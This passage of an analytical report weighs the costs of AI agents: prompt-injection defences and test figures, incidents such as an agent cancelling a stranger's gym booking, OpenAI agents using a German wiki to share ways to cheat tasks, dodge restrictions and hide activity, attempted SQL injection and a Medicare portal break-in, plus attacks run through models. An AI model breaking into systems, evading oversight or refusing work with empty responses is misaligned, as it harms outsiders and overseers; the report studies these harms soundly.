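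Agents can also resist attacks in a less useful way, by returning nothing. The security company Reco found that two Claude models earned nearly the same safety score in its attack tests, but Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time and Opus 4.8 only 1%. An empty response protects the user's data, but the user has to do the task some other way, probably without knowing what went wrong. An attacker who only wanted to stop the agent from working would have succeeded. Reco's results don't show how often Fable 5 returns empty responses when nobody is attacking it.

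**Separate checks.** Developers can also add separate software that scans what the agent reads or reviews what it is about to do. Anthropic tested its browser agent against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. With Opus 4.5, new safeguards cut the attacker's success rate from 8.0% to 1.4%. The reduction was proportionally smaller when Opus 4.6 operated a computer by viewing the screen. VentureBeat reports that safeguards lowered the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

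In Dots, a second model reviews certain actions and can block them. OpenAI tested this reviewer on 180 altered records of real work, in which the Dot was about to do something the user had not allowed. The reviewer did slightly worse when the user's permission was ambiguous. OpenAI also replayed 5,000 unaltered requests to see how many it would reject.

The second test matters because attacks may be rare. If one action in a million results from an attack and a reviewer wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate actions, it will block about 10,000 legitimate actions for every attack. Some checks can be narrower. For example, OpenAI checks links before an agent opens them, because a web address can carry stolen data. Allowing only trusted sites would be simpler, but it would shut the agent out of the rest of the web, and data could still leak through trusted sites that redirect visitors elsewhere.

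**Confirmation by the user.** OpenAI gives its agents rules on when to stop and ask the user, such as before a purchase. It tested the rules in realistic office software with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, so the resulting figures include the agents' own mistakes and are not attack success rates.

| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without rules | GPT-5.6 Sol, with rules | GPT-6 Astra, without rules | GPT-6 Astra, with rules |
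|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The rules helped GPT-5.6 Sol a great deal. Astra was already more careful, and the rules reduced its unauthorized transactions but not its data leaks. This may be because a payment is easier for an agent to identify than private information in a document it is attaching.

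Answering five confirmation requests a day at 20 seconds each takes almost 12 minutes a week, more than the ten minutes that the agent saved in the earlier example. Users who approve by reflex, which AI Now calls "prompt fatigue", save that time but lose much of the protection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* advises users to give narrow instructions and review confirmations carefully, but both require some of the effort that the agent was supposed to save.

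**Keeping untrusted text away from decisions.** Training and reviewers make attacks less likely to succeed, but a suitable design can rule out some outcomes entirely. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft has developed a system called FIDES that uses information flow control. In such systems, ordinary software labels text by its source and applies the same label to anything derived from it. A fixed rule can then stop the agent from, for example, making a payment because of a stranger's email, however persuasive the email is.

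The same rule would stop an agent from paying a genuine invoice, because the amount and account number also come from someone else's email. The user would have to approve the payment or keep a list of known suppliers. An agent that files documents or searches a company's own records might lose little usefulness under the rule, but none of the developers' results above measure that loss.

Limits on what an agent can do are cruder but easier to add. OpenAI compares a support agent to a human employee who can give refunds, whose employer expects some customers to be dishonest and so caps the amount. Lowering the cap from $1,000 to $50 would cut the maximum loss from any one deception by 95%, even if the attack success rate stayed the same. But customers with a valid claim for $200 would have to wait for a person to handle it.

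### From success rates to losses

In the earlier example, prompt injection cost each user $7.30 a year, assuming that one page in 10,000 carried an attack and 1% of attacks succeeded. If 0.21% succeed, as with Astra, the loss falls to $1.53. At GPT-6 Sol's 2.87%, it rises to about $21. An agent worth $130 a year to its user would justify either loss. One that added only $26 over a chatbot would be clearly worthwhile with Astra but barely so with GPT-6 Sol. A firm that chose the cheaper model would keep all the savings, while its customers might bear some of the extra losses.

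The other numbers in this calculation are still invented. Tests don't measure how many pages carry attacks, and a leaked lunch appointment and an emptied bank account can each count as one success. Counting successes also doesn't separate the deployer's losses from those of other people, such as the customer whose order GPT-Red cancelled, who had not chosen to rely on the vending machine's agent.

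Even the measured success rate could be higher or lower than the rate in real attacks. Gray Swan selected its attacks from contests among people trying to hijack agents, and many real attempts may be cruder than these. But a determined criminal can spend months on one target and use methods that no developer has trained against. Models may also behave more cautiously when they recognize a test. In 8.83% of runs in OpenAI's simulation of everyday coding work, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it had recognized a test.

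None of these tests included a human doing the same job. If an office worker would fall for 3% of fraudulent emails and an agent falls for 0.21%, giving the agent the mailbox could make the company safer, provided the agent had no more access than the worker and attackers did not send it far more emails. A direct comparison would give both the same mailbox, with attacks suited to each, and record how often they were fooled and how much of the real work they finished.

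## Incidents in which agents doing legitimate work harmed others

Agents can harm others even when nobody is trying to hijack them, a situation that attack tests don't cover. In August 2026, ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, reported that a man named Andrew had asked an agent to book him into a gym class, and that the agent had cancelled a stranger's place on a waiting list.

Andrew works for an Australian company that sells AI products to other businesses, according to Information Age. His agent was OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer, with Anthropic's Claude as its language model. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the agent found a flaw in the gym's booking software that let it reserve classes months further ahead than the gym allowed.

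Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, so he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the agent's answer that the software had "zero authorisations checks on cancelling other people's reservations". The agent had tested this on the person in first place.

That moved Andrew up only to third. He told the agent to undo the cancellation, but the software did check permissions for new bookings, so the agent couldn't put the other customer back. That person could rejoin only at the end of the list, according to 紫牛新闻's *澳洲男子让AI代订健身课程，未料AI变“黑客”踢走排位靠前顾客* (2026). Andrew then had the agent write to the software's maker about the flaw.

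The loss was small, and the public knows about it only because the agent reported what it had done and Andrew told a journalist. The customer who lost the place may have blamed an ordinary glitch.

The confused deputy here was the gym's software, which cancelled a booking for someone who had no right to cancel it. Andrew had not given his agent any power over other customers, but the agent could reach whatever the gym's site failed to protect. What an agent can do therefore depends partly on other people's security.

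The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber intelligence agency, published advice the next day. ASD (2026) describes the behavior as "specification gaming", which means achieving a goal through a loophole that conflicts with what the user intended. It recommends that people give agents only low-risk tasks and approve their actions, particularly when these may affect other users. Sticking to low-risk tasks would not have helped Andrew, because booking a gym class seems low-risk. Requiring his approval might have helped, since he would presumably have refused to remove a stranger.

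紫牛新闻 reports that legal experts consider it unclear whether the user, the AI's developer or the maker of the booking software would be liable. Under Shavell's principle, much of the responsibility might fall on the software's maker, which needed to add only one more permission check. But many small sites have similar gaps, and an agent maker that stopped its product from exploiting them would protect all these sites at once.

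### The German wiki

In the spring of 2026, agents that OpenAI was running internally took over DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. The site was 25 years old and had only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. The agents were working on timed tasks that required finding information on the web. They used the wiki as a message board, where they shared ways to cheat on their tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing.

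OpenAI agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on May 11 and succeeded on May 24, according to tbreak's report on an account by the researchers who found the activity. Those researchers put the total at roughly 18,000 posts. Seetharaman and Satter, who broke the story for Reuters on September 4 in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, counted more than 15,000 edits.

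The main loss was the time of the wiki's volunteer moderator. Business Today (2026) reports that the moderator noticed spam on June 2 and deleted pages one by one every evening for six weeks, which took tens of hours. The agents made backup pages as the moderator deleted pages. If the work took 30 hours and the moderator's time was worth $30 an hour, the loss was $900.

The moderator could see the spam but couldn't tell who was behind it. In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd discovered who was while searching the internet for unauthorized agent activity. About half of the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, and most of the traffic came from Microsoft cloud servers of a kind OpenAI uses.

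OpenAI officials had already known for weeks, according to Seetharaman and Satter's sources. The company denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. It also disputed an outside expert's view that the agents attempted hacking when they tried to tamper with the site. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company classed the episode as misalignment, meaning an AI system's failure to follow human intentions, and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such cases. OpenAI promised to publish one, SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

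Researchers soon found traces of the agents on at least 12 more sites, several of which Nolan (2026) lists in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. Agents made almost 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. They also collected access keys that people had carelessly left online and used them to download public crime statistics from the FBI. In the process, they left one person's key in a publicly readable log on a Vanderbilt University site. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) concluded that this behavior did not amount to hacking. Even so, the key was now exposed in another place, though its owner had not used an agent or dealt with OpenAI.

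### Searches that led to attempted break-ins

Other agents did try to hack sites while looking for ordinary facts. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) describe three cases in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, a report from the AI research lab Transluce. Urlquery.net is a service that opens a web address and checks whether it is dangerous. Agents used it to fetch pages they couldn't reach directly, and its public records preserved many of their requests.

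One agent tried to get figures on drug enforcement in Thailand by requesting the data directly, then by using a service that converts web pages to text, and finally by packing a small program into a web address. In May and June, agents went further and probed three data providers for security flaws: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Cable and colleagues link the probes of Data USA and the Australian institute to the OpenAI agents that had used the German wiki. They saw only a few probes and no sign of success, but the records do not include private scans.

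Their follow-up, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), traces one attempt to what was probably the original question. Google's DeepSearchQA, a public test of research agents, includes a question about which of four states had the most school counselors per student reported as a victim of race-related harassment. On June 17, agents made more than 200,000 requests to the US Department of Education site that holds the answer. In one, they tried a simple SQL injection, replacing a state's number with `1 OR 1=1`, but it failed.

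More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". A department spokesperson found no evidence of any impact on the website or its databases (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). Cable and colleagues also found 13 attack attempts among 899 requests to Canada's national archives, from agents apparently looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. The researchers do not confidently attribute these to OpenAI.

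In *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, Smalley (2026) reports similar findings by the digital forensics company Asymmetric Security, which identified 55 sites from which OpenAI's agents had taken data between March and September. Most of the data was public, but the agents had also tried to create accounts and find exposed configuration files.

Training may help explain this behavior. If a developer rewards a model for correct answers regardless of how it got them, training will strengthen any method that works, including a break-in. Cable and colleagues say their evidence is consistent with agents learning such methods over one or more training runs but doesn't prove it.

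### Australia's Medicare statistics

One agent succeeded in breaking into the online portal where Services Australia publishes spending figures for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme it runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents that the government gave to parliament. Early on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending when it found that it could make the portal's server carry out instructions without a password.

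The agent read parts of the server's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information or passwords, or that it had deleted anything. The portal held only non-sensitive statistics, according to Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal*.

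OpenAI found the incident in a later review of billions of training and evaluation runs, and had recorded it internally by August 12. It told Services Australia on September 10, 83 days after the break-in, by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email a day and a half later and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 23, after raising his "extreme concern" with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

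The government's response probably cost more than the damage. Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026) reports that Albanese ordered a forensic investigation. The government also set up a taskforce and a rapid review. If ten officials spent a month on this at $70 an hour, their time alone would cost about $112,000. Such costs are hard to avoid even when the data is harmless, because an agency can't know what an intruder took until it checks.

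Services Australia learned of a flaw that a criminal might have found first, but OpenAI could have offered the agency this benefit through authorized security testing.

By late September OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organizations about its agents' activity, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). The cases ranged from bypassed access controls to unwanted posts on other people's sites, which the company calls "agent spam". Agents had also sent training and evaluation data to outside services, and OpenAI had to remove users' images from hosting sites. The loss of privacy may matter more to the people in those images than anything the agent read on the Medicare server.

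### OpenClaw as a way into other systems

An agent can also harm outsiders after somebody takes it over, in which case its owner is a victim too. OpenClaw is most useful when it can reach its user's email, files and chat apps, and that access makes it valuable to an attacker. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. Anyone who opened a misconfigured panel could read the agent's passwords, download months of private messages and pose as the user to write to their contacts, who had not chosen to use OpenClaw. Many of the exposed panels may never have had an intruder, though.

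Users can add abilities to OpenClaw by downloading "skills" from ClawHub, a public store. An experiment by O'Reilly showed how easily an attacker could reach users through the store. Someone might install a skill to manage their calendar without noticing that it also contains instructions to copy their email. App stores also carry malicious apps, but a phone normally limits an app to the permissions the user gave it. A malicious skill may be able to use everything the agent can reach.

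An attack on the coding assistant Cline spread OpenClaw to people who hadn't asked for it. Cline's developers used a Claude agent to sort problem reports, which anyone with a GitHub account could file. On January 28, 2026, an attacker filed a report whose title contained an instruction to install a package. The attacker then exploited several other weaknesses to get malicious code into an official Cline update. The update installed OpenClaw on thousands of computers and gave it full access to the system.

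The attack began with prompt injection. Least privilege might have stopped it there, because an agent that sorts reports does not need to install software. The damage spread because thousands of people trusted the same update, which makes this a small example of systemic risk. Most of those affected had no say in how Cline's developers sorted reports.

Written instructions are a poor substitute for such limits. Summer Yue had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting things anyway, and she couldn't stop it from her phone.

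### How serious the losses were

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, as the most severe incident of this kind the company has identified. Known losses in most of the other cases were small.

| Case | Origin | Known loss to others | Could an ordinary script have caused it? |
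|---|---|---|---|
| Gym booking | Product | One place on a waiting list | Only if written to cancel other people's bookings |
| German wiki | Internal runs | Tens of hours of a moderator's time | Yes |
| Education Department site | Probably internal runs | Heavy traffic, with no reported impact | The traffic, yes; the attack, only if written for it |
| Medicare portal | Internal run | Exposure of program files, cost of the investigation | Only if written to attack |
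| Cline update | Product | Unwanted software on thousands of computers | Partly, since the first step relied on an agent |

Spam programs have defaced wikis for decades, and a badly written script can easily send a site 200,000 requests in a day. But an ordinary script doesn't turn to hacking when a search fails. Somebody has to write the attack, and a person who wants a gym class or a table of health spending rarely would. Many small sites have been safe mainly because nobody had a reason to attack them. If agents try to break in whenever a task gets difficult, the owners of those sites will have to pay for better security.

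Any estimate of the harm from ordinary use should count the internal runs separately. Nobody would train agents without expecting people to use them, so harm from these runs counts against agents as a whole, but it doesn't grow with each new customer. Suppose a year of training runs costs outsiders $5 million. Spread over 10 million users, that is 50 cents each, which is small compared with even the $26 a year of value that an agent might add over a chatbot. The harm and benefits of a finished product both grow with use.

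A company can also prevent much of the harm from internal runs without making its products less useful, for instance by giving agents in training a stored copy of the web. Such copies would have gaps, and agents might learn less from them. But the main obstacle, as Anderson described, is that the developer pays for the precaution while people like the moderator of a German wiki get the benefit.

Companies besides OpenAI have had such incidents. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during security tests, as Demir (2026) reports in *Avustralya'da yapay zeka, kullanıcısını spor dersine kaydetmek için başka birini listeden sildi*. Sibenco, writing for company boards, notes that incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and a second one at OpenAI, all arose in the test environment of one outside firm, Irregular. The three companies therefore shared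 a weak point through a supplier they had hired to make their models safer.

The internal runs are relevant to products. Andrew's agent, a product running another company's model, also exploited a flaw to complete an errand. Commercial agents usually have more safeguards than the one that broke into the Medicare portal, so they may exploit flaws much less often, but they also carry out far more errands for the public.

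### Missing rates and unnoticed harm

OpenAI's figures don't reliably show how often agents harm outsiders. If "dozens" of affected organizations means 50, and "billions" of runs means 2 billion, there was one affected organization for every 40 million runs. But thousands of runs may have affected the same organization, as on the German wiki, and many runs may have had no internet access and so no chance to harm anyone. OpenAI's review was also still under way.

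Public incident databases don't solve the problem. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarize news reports. The monitor has at least three entries for the German wiki incident. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start to May 2023, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the episode to spring 2024. Both dates are wrong. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) merges the incident with a separate breach. Anyone who counted these entries would count one incident three times.

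Undetected incidents are harder to correct for. Services Australia learned of the break-in only because OpenAI told it. Researchers traced the wiki's visitors partly because many had OpenAI's name in their accounts, and found the attempted hacks because agents had used services that publish their records. An agent that used a private service and an ordinary username would have left much less evidence.

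The harms that people notice may also differ from those they miss. An agent that cancels a stranger's booking makes a better news story than one that copies a client list into the wrong document. The clients may never find out about the copying, and the agent's owner has little reason to check for it.

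## Cases of attackers and defenders using agents

The agents in those incidents broke into websites while trying to do something else. Spies and criminals also run agents specifically to break in. The most serious claim about the internet's security is that such agents can find and exploit flaws faster than people can repair them.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that the low cost of attacks matters more than their sophistication. Tailored attacks used to take experts so long that attackers saved them for valuable targets and used crude automated tools on everyone else. Suppose a tailored attack on a dental practice has a 1% chance of earning $20,000. The expected gain is $200, so nobody would pay an expert $5,000 to try it. If an agent can make the attempt for $20, the attacker earns an average of $180 per attempt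 and can try thousands of other practices too.

### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for espionage. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the group had roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

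People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and its operator for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours copying and sorting a database, and its operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. Operators accounted for roughly 3% to 5% of the working time in these examples, so a few of them could have run many break-ins at once.

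The supervisors had a lot to check because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that didn't work or "discoveries" that were already public. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But an attacker who tries a false password usually loses only a little time, so these mistakes matter less in an attack than in most legitimate jobs.

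Outsiders can't easily check the account because the report names no victims and omits the technical traces that other companies could use to look for the same intruders. Anthropic also calls the campaign the first documented attack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", which seems at odds with its description of people approving each important step. The company has a commercial interest in showing that its models are powerful, but parts of the account are embarrassing for it. For example, the operators got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences.

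Anthropic spent ten days investigating, banned the accounts as it found them, and notified victims and the authorities. It could do this because the spies were using its service.

### JadePuffer

Ransomware attackers lock a victim's data and demand payment to release it. In July 2026, the security company Sysdig reported a ransomware attack that it believes a language model ran entirely (Clark, 2026, *JADEPUFFER*). The attacker, which Sysdig calls JadePuffer, first broke into a server running software for building AI applications. It then attacked its real target, another owner's production database server, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and then deleted whole databases.

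Sysdig does not name the owner of either machine. The attacker left a ransom note, but the agent never saved the decryption key, so the victim couldn't recover the records even by paying. The agent wrote in its comments that it had copied the data elsewhere first, but Sysdig found no evidence of this.

The attack code was full of explanations that people rarely write in throwaway commands, and the attacker diagnosed and fixed a failed login in 31 seconds. This is good evidence that a model wrote and ran the commands, but not that it worked without human help. Sysdig couldn't see the agent's instructions and doesn't know where it got the database password. If a person supplied it, they did an important part of the job.

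*The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) reports a more skeptical view from Aaron Walton of Expel, another security company. Walton points out that a person still directs the model, and considers this attacker unskilled because the attack left no stored key and no Bitcoin address for payment. Clark does report an address, but it is an example address from Bitcoin's documentation. It also belongs to a working wallet, so Sysdig can't tell whether the model copied it from its training data or the attacker controlled it.

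An incompetent attacker can do a victim more harm than a competent one. Professional gangs have a reason to keep the decryption key, because victims won't pay if paying never gets their data back. JadePuffer's victim lost the records permanently, and the attacker may have earned nothing. If agents allow more unskilled people to attempt such crimes, victims' losses could grow much faster than criminals' profits.

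However, the case is weak evidence that agents exploit flaws faster than people can fix them. The main weaknesses on the database server had been public for years, so its owner had plenty of time to fix them. Clark worries that agents make it almost free to try every old flaw on every neglected machine.

### PHP2Shell

A better test of the claim came in October 2026. PHP is a programming language behind up to 70% of the world's websites, according to CBS News' *What to know about the PHP bug*. In August, the security firm Calif had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP during an audit that OpenAI funded. Some weeks later, Google's security team Wiz independently found the same flaw and a second one, using models from OpenAI and Google. The flaws, which researchers named PHP2Shell, could let a stranger take control of a web server without a password.

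OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of preparation, in which PHP's maintainers led work on the fixes while Wiz, Cloudflare and others helped prepare protections. They aimed to protect the largest web hosts before the public release on October 21. But word leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, as Irei (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell postmortem*. European and British cyber agencies advised organizations to take systems offline, according to Constantin (2026) in *PHP2Shell*.

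Observers disagree about how well the secrecy worked. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, calls the process a model of cooperation that broke down at the last moment. The security journalist Zack Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, concluded nine days after the release that the secrecy had largely held and had probably prevented many break-ins. Both could be right if rumors of a serious flaw spread widely but few attackers learned the details.

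OpenAI presented the discovery of the PHP2Shell flaws as proof that AI can find such flaws before criminals do. But Amazon detected an attempt to exploit them four days before they were publicly disclosed (Poireault, 2026). Zack Whittaker writes that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

Researchers had found the bugs in 2024, before the AI-assisted audit, but nobody could exploit them then, so they went unfixed. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that PHP's small team of maintainers knew about them. Much of the new work was therefore showing that a known bug was dangerous. Calif said that it had used only generally available models, and that its knowledge of PHP's history mattered more than the model. This means that AI deserves less of the credit, but also that an attacker with similar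 knowledge could have used the same models.

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported mass activity by attackers within a day of the patches' release. By October 26, one research group had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The confirmed successes were 35 break-ins to decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately set up to favor the attacker. The security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew a statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency.

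Two days later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network with ties to the US government. That would be a serious loss, but not the collapse many people had feared. Some victims may not yet know they were compromised.

By December, Irei was asking whether PHP2Shell had been a real emergency or an overreaction. The answer depends on what attackers would have done without the audit. Suppose the emergency cost $500 million, including attacks on sites that patched late, while a surprise attack would have cost $5 billion. The audit was worthwhile if attackers had more than a 10% chance of finding the flaws first. The chance was well above 10% if the attackers whose work Amazon saw had found the flaws independently, but it might have been much lower if the details had leaked from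 the people preparing the patches.

### Finding flaws and repairing them

In *PHP2Shell exposes cybersecurity’s new AI paradox*, Sandle (2026) argues that finding flaws is becoming easier than fixing them. Australian government guidance, *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, says that finding a flaw doesn't improve security on its own.

The maintainers fixed both PHP flaws in all four versions they updated on October 21, so the audit's repair rate for flaws was 100%, but a much smaller share of machines had been patched. At the end of October, Zack Whittaker wrote that millions of websites and servers were still unpatched, and many servers ran outdated versions of PHP.

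The same distinction applies to any AI program that reports how many flaws it has found. Suppose one reports 1,000 flaws, of which 700 are real. If maintainers fix half of the real ones, and 60% of the affected machines install each fix, the average affected machine is rid of 210 flaws, which is a real benefit but only 21% of the number announced.

False alarms also use up the time of people who could be making repairs. Many AI-generated reports have turned out to be minor bugs or no bugs at all, according to *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026). A volunteer who has ten hours a week and needs half an hour to check each report would have no time left for repairs after 20 false alarms. The PHP Foundation says reports are increasing while its number of contributors stays about the same.

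OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidized access to its security program for defenders who lack resources. It has also proposed a five-stage plan for handling flaws that AI finds, in which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*). Access to a model will help most if the model can also write and test repairs. Zhuo and colleagues list results in which the best agents completed 78.8% of tasks in a popular test of ordinary software fixes, but only 22.3% in a test of security fixes. The tests also differ in other ways, and today's models are considerably better than the ones tested.

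The clearest success for early discovery has been in cryptography. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, so that breaking a 128-bit key, for example, would take about 2⁶⁴ steps instead of 2¹²⁸. Claude and one researcher found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000, after experts had studied HAWK for two years. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, and since nobody had deployed it, there was nothing to replace.

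Old systems are harder to fix. In November, Google DeepMind announced that its agents, guided by experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an obsolete form of encryption that some systems still use. Owners of those systems have to move to stronger keys, and some may not know they depend on the old ones.

Anthropic and OpenAI have found other weaknesses that they haven't made public. The companies wrote in their December 2026 *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They believe the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, but outsiders can't judge that without the details. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favors careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because other countries and laboratories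 may make the same discoveries.

### The cost of hurried patching

Repairing software quickly can break it. Between November 11 and 17, 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government and the companies had found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

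The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. That official explanation for one outage is not enough to blame AI for the grounded flights.

Patching immediately can cause a lot of disruption, even when it is the sensible choice. Suppose an emergency patch has a 2% chance of taking a shop's website down for a day, which would cost $2,000. Waiting a week to test the patch brings a 0.5% chance of a $50,000 break-in. The expected cost is $40 for patching now and $250 for waiting, so the shop should patch now. But if a million similar shops do the same, about 20,000 of them will lose a day's business. A fair account would count those losses as a cost of AI-assisted discovery and weigh them against the break-ins that patching prevented.

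### Which harms count against ordinary use

Blocking consumer agents would not have stopped any of the attacks above. JadePuffer's operator could have used a stolen account, which Clark notes would cut the cost of an attack to almost nothing. Other criminals can use an open-weight model, as Guan and colleagues' experimental worm did. Zhuo and colleagues point out that people who control their own model can remove its safeguards.

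It is still reasonable to count part of the harm against ordinary use, because customers' money helps pay for the models that attackers use, and people who set up agents create new targets. JadePuffer got in through a server for building AI applications and searched it for keys to AI services, which a thief could use to run more agents at someone else's expense. The espionage group used the same coding agent that Anthropic sells to programmers, so there was no separate criminal product to ban.

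| Harm | If consumer agents disappeared | If companies stopped selling any agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked shopping or email agents | Would end | Would end |
| Break-ins through servers used to build agents | Would fall slightly | Would fall a lot |
| Attacks run through commercial coding agents | Little change | Attackers would have to switch tools |
| Attacks run with open-weight models | Little change | Little change at first, and perhaps slower improvement later |

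Selling agents as a service also helps security, because the seller can watch for misuse. Anthropic found the espionage campaign in its own records. It couldn't have done so if the group had run a model on the group's own computers. Driving attackers away from commercial services might leave them with weaker tools but make them harder to catch.

The effect of customers' money is best measured by how much sooner it brings the models that criminals use. Suppose criminals' agents cost the public $6 billion a year, and the models behind them would arrive two months later without revenue from consumer agents. That delay would avoid about $1 billion in losses once, rather than $6 billion every year. If defenders used the same models to prevent $4 billion in losses a year, the delay would also cost them about $670 million. The net harm from the revenue would therefore be about $330 million, or a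 one-off $33 for each of 10 million users. An agent worth $130 a year to its user could justify that, but the harm per user would be much higher if the revenue sped up progress by a year.

Anyone making a decision about consumer agents should therefore count all the hijackings and extra targets, plus a share of other crime that reflects how much sooner it happens. Whether to build such capable models at all is a separate decision, which should take into account every attack they make possible and every attack they help prevent. Meredith Whittaker's statement to Fortune covered both AI in general and agents in particular, so it does not separate the two decisions.

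### Losses now and gains later

Anthropic says it keeps releasing such models because the abilities attackers misuse are also crucial for defense. OpenAI likewise accepts that what helped find the PHP flaws can also help attackers develop exploits. Many defenders hope AI will eventually favor them, even if attackers do better at first, because repairs last and developers can inspect code before attackers see it.

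Suppose an old program contains 1,000 hidden flaws, and researchers find and fix 50 a year. Fixing them all would take 20 years. Now suppose agents help find 400 a year, but maintainers can fix only 200. After two and a half years, people would have found every flaw, but 500 would still need fixing. Maintainers would finish after five years, 15 years sooner than without agents. But for most of those five years, the program would contain hundreds of flaws that defenders knew about and that attackers with similar agents could find.

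This outcome assumes that nobody adds new flaws. If AI-written code added 250 a year, the total would grow by 50 a year and the program would never be safe. If maintainers could fix all 400 flaws they found each year, they would clear the program in just under seven years, even with these additions. The result therefore depends heavily on the people and tools that make repairs. New flaws are a concern because human review declined at the company He and colleagues studied.

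Zhuo and colleagues doubt that finding flaws will be enough, because a list of flaws doesn't show which ones attackers will combine or use first. They want defenders to build agents that can attack, confine them to closed and audited test networks, and use what they learn to train agents that can only defend. This would help defenders repair the most dangerous flaws first. It would also create attacking agents that thieves might copy, so the plan depends on keeping those networks secure.

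The people who lose during the transition may not be the ones who gain later. A large web host with its own security team may hear of a flaw before the public and patch it within hours, so it benefits from almost every discovery. A small shop may run its website on a version of PHP that a contractor installed years ago. Each flaw that researchers publish gives attackers another way into that site, and the shop's owner may never learn that a patch exists.

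## Statistics and surveys on traffic, incidents and losses

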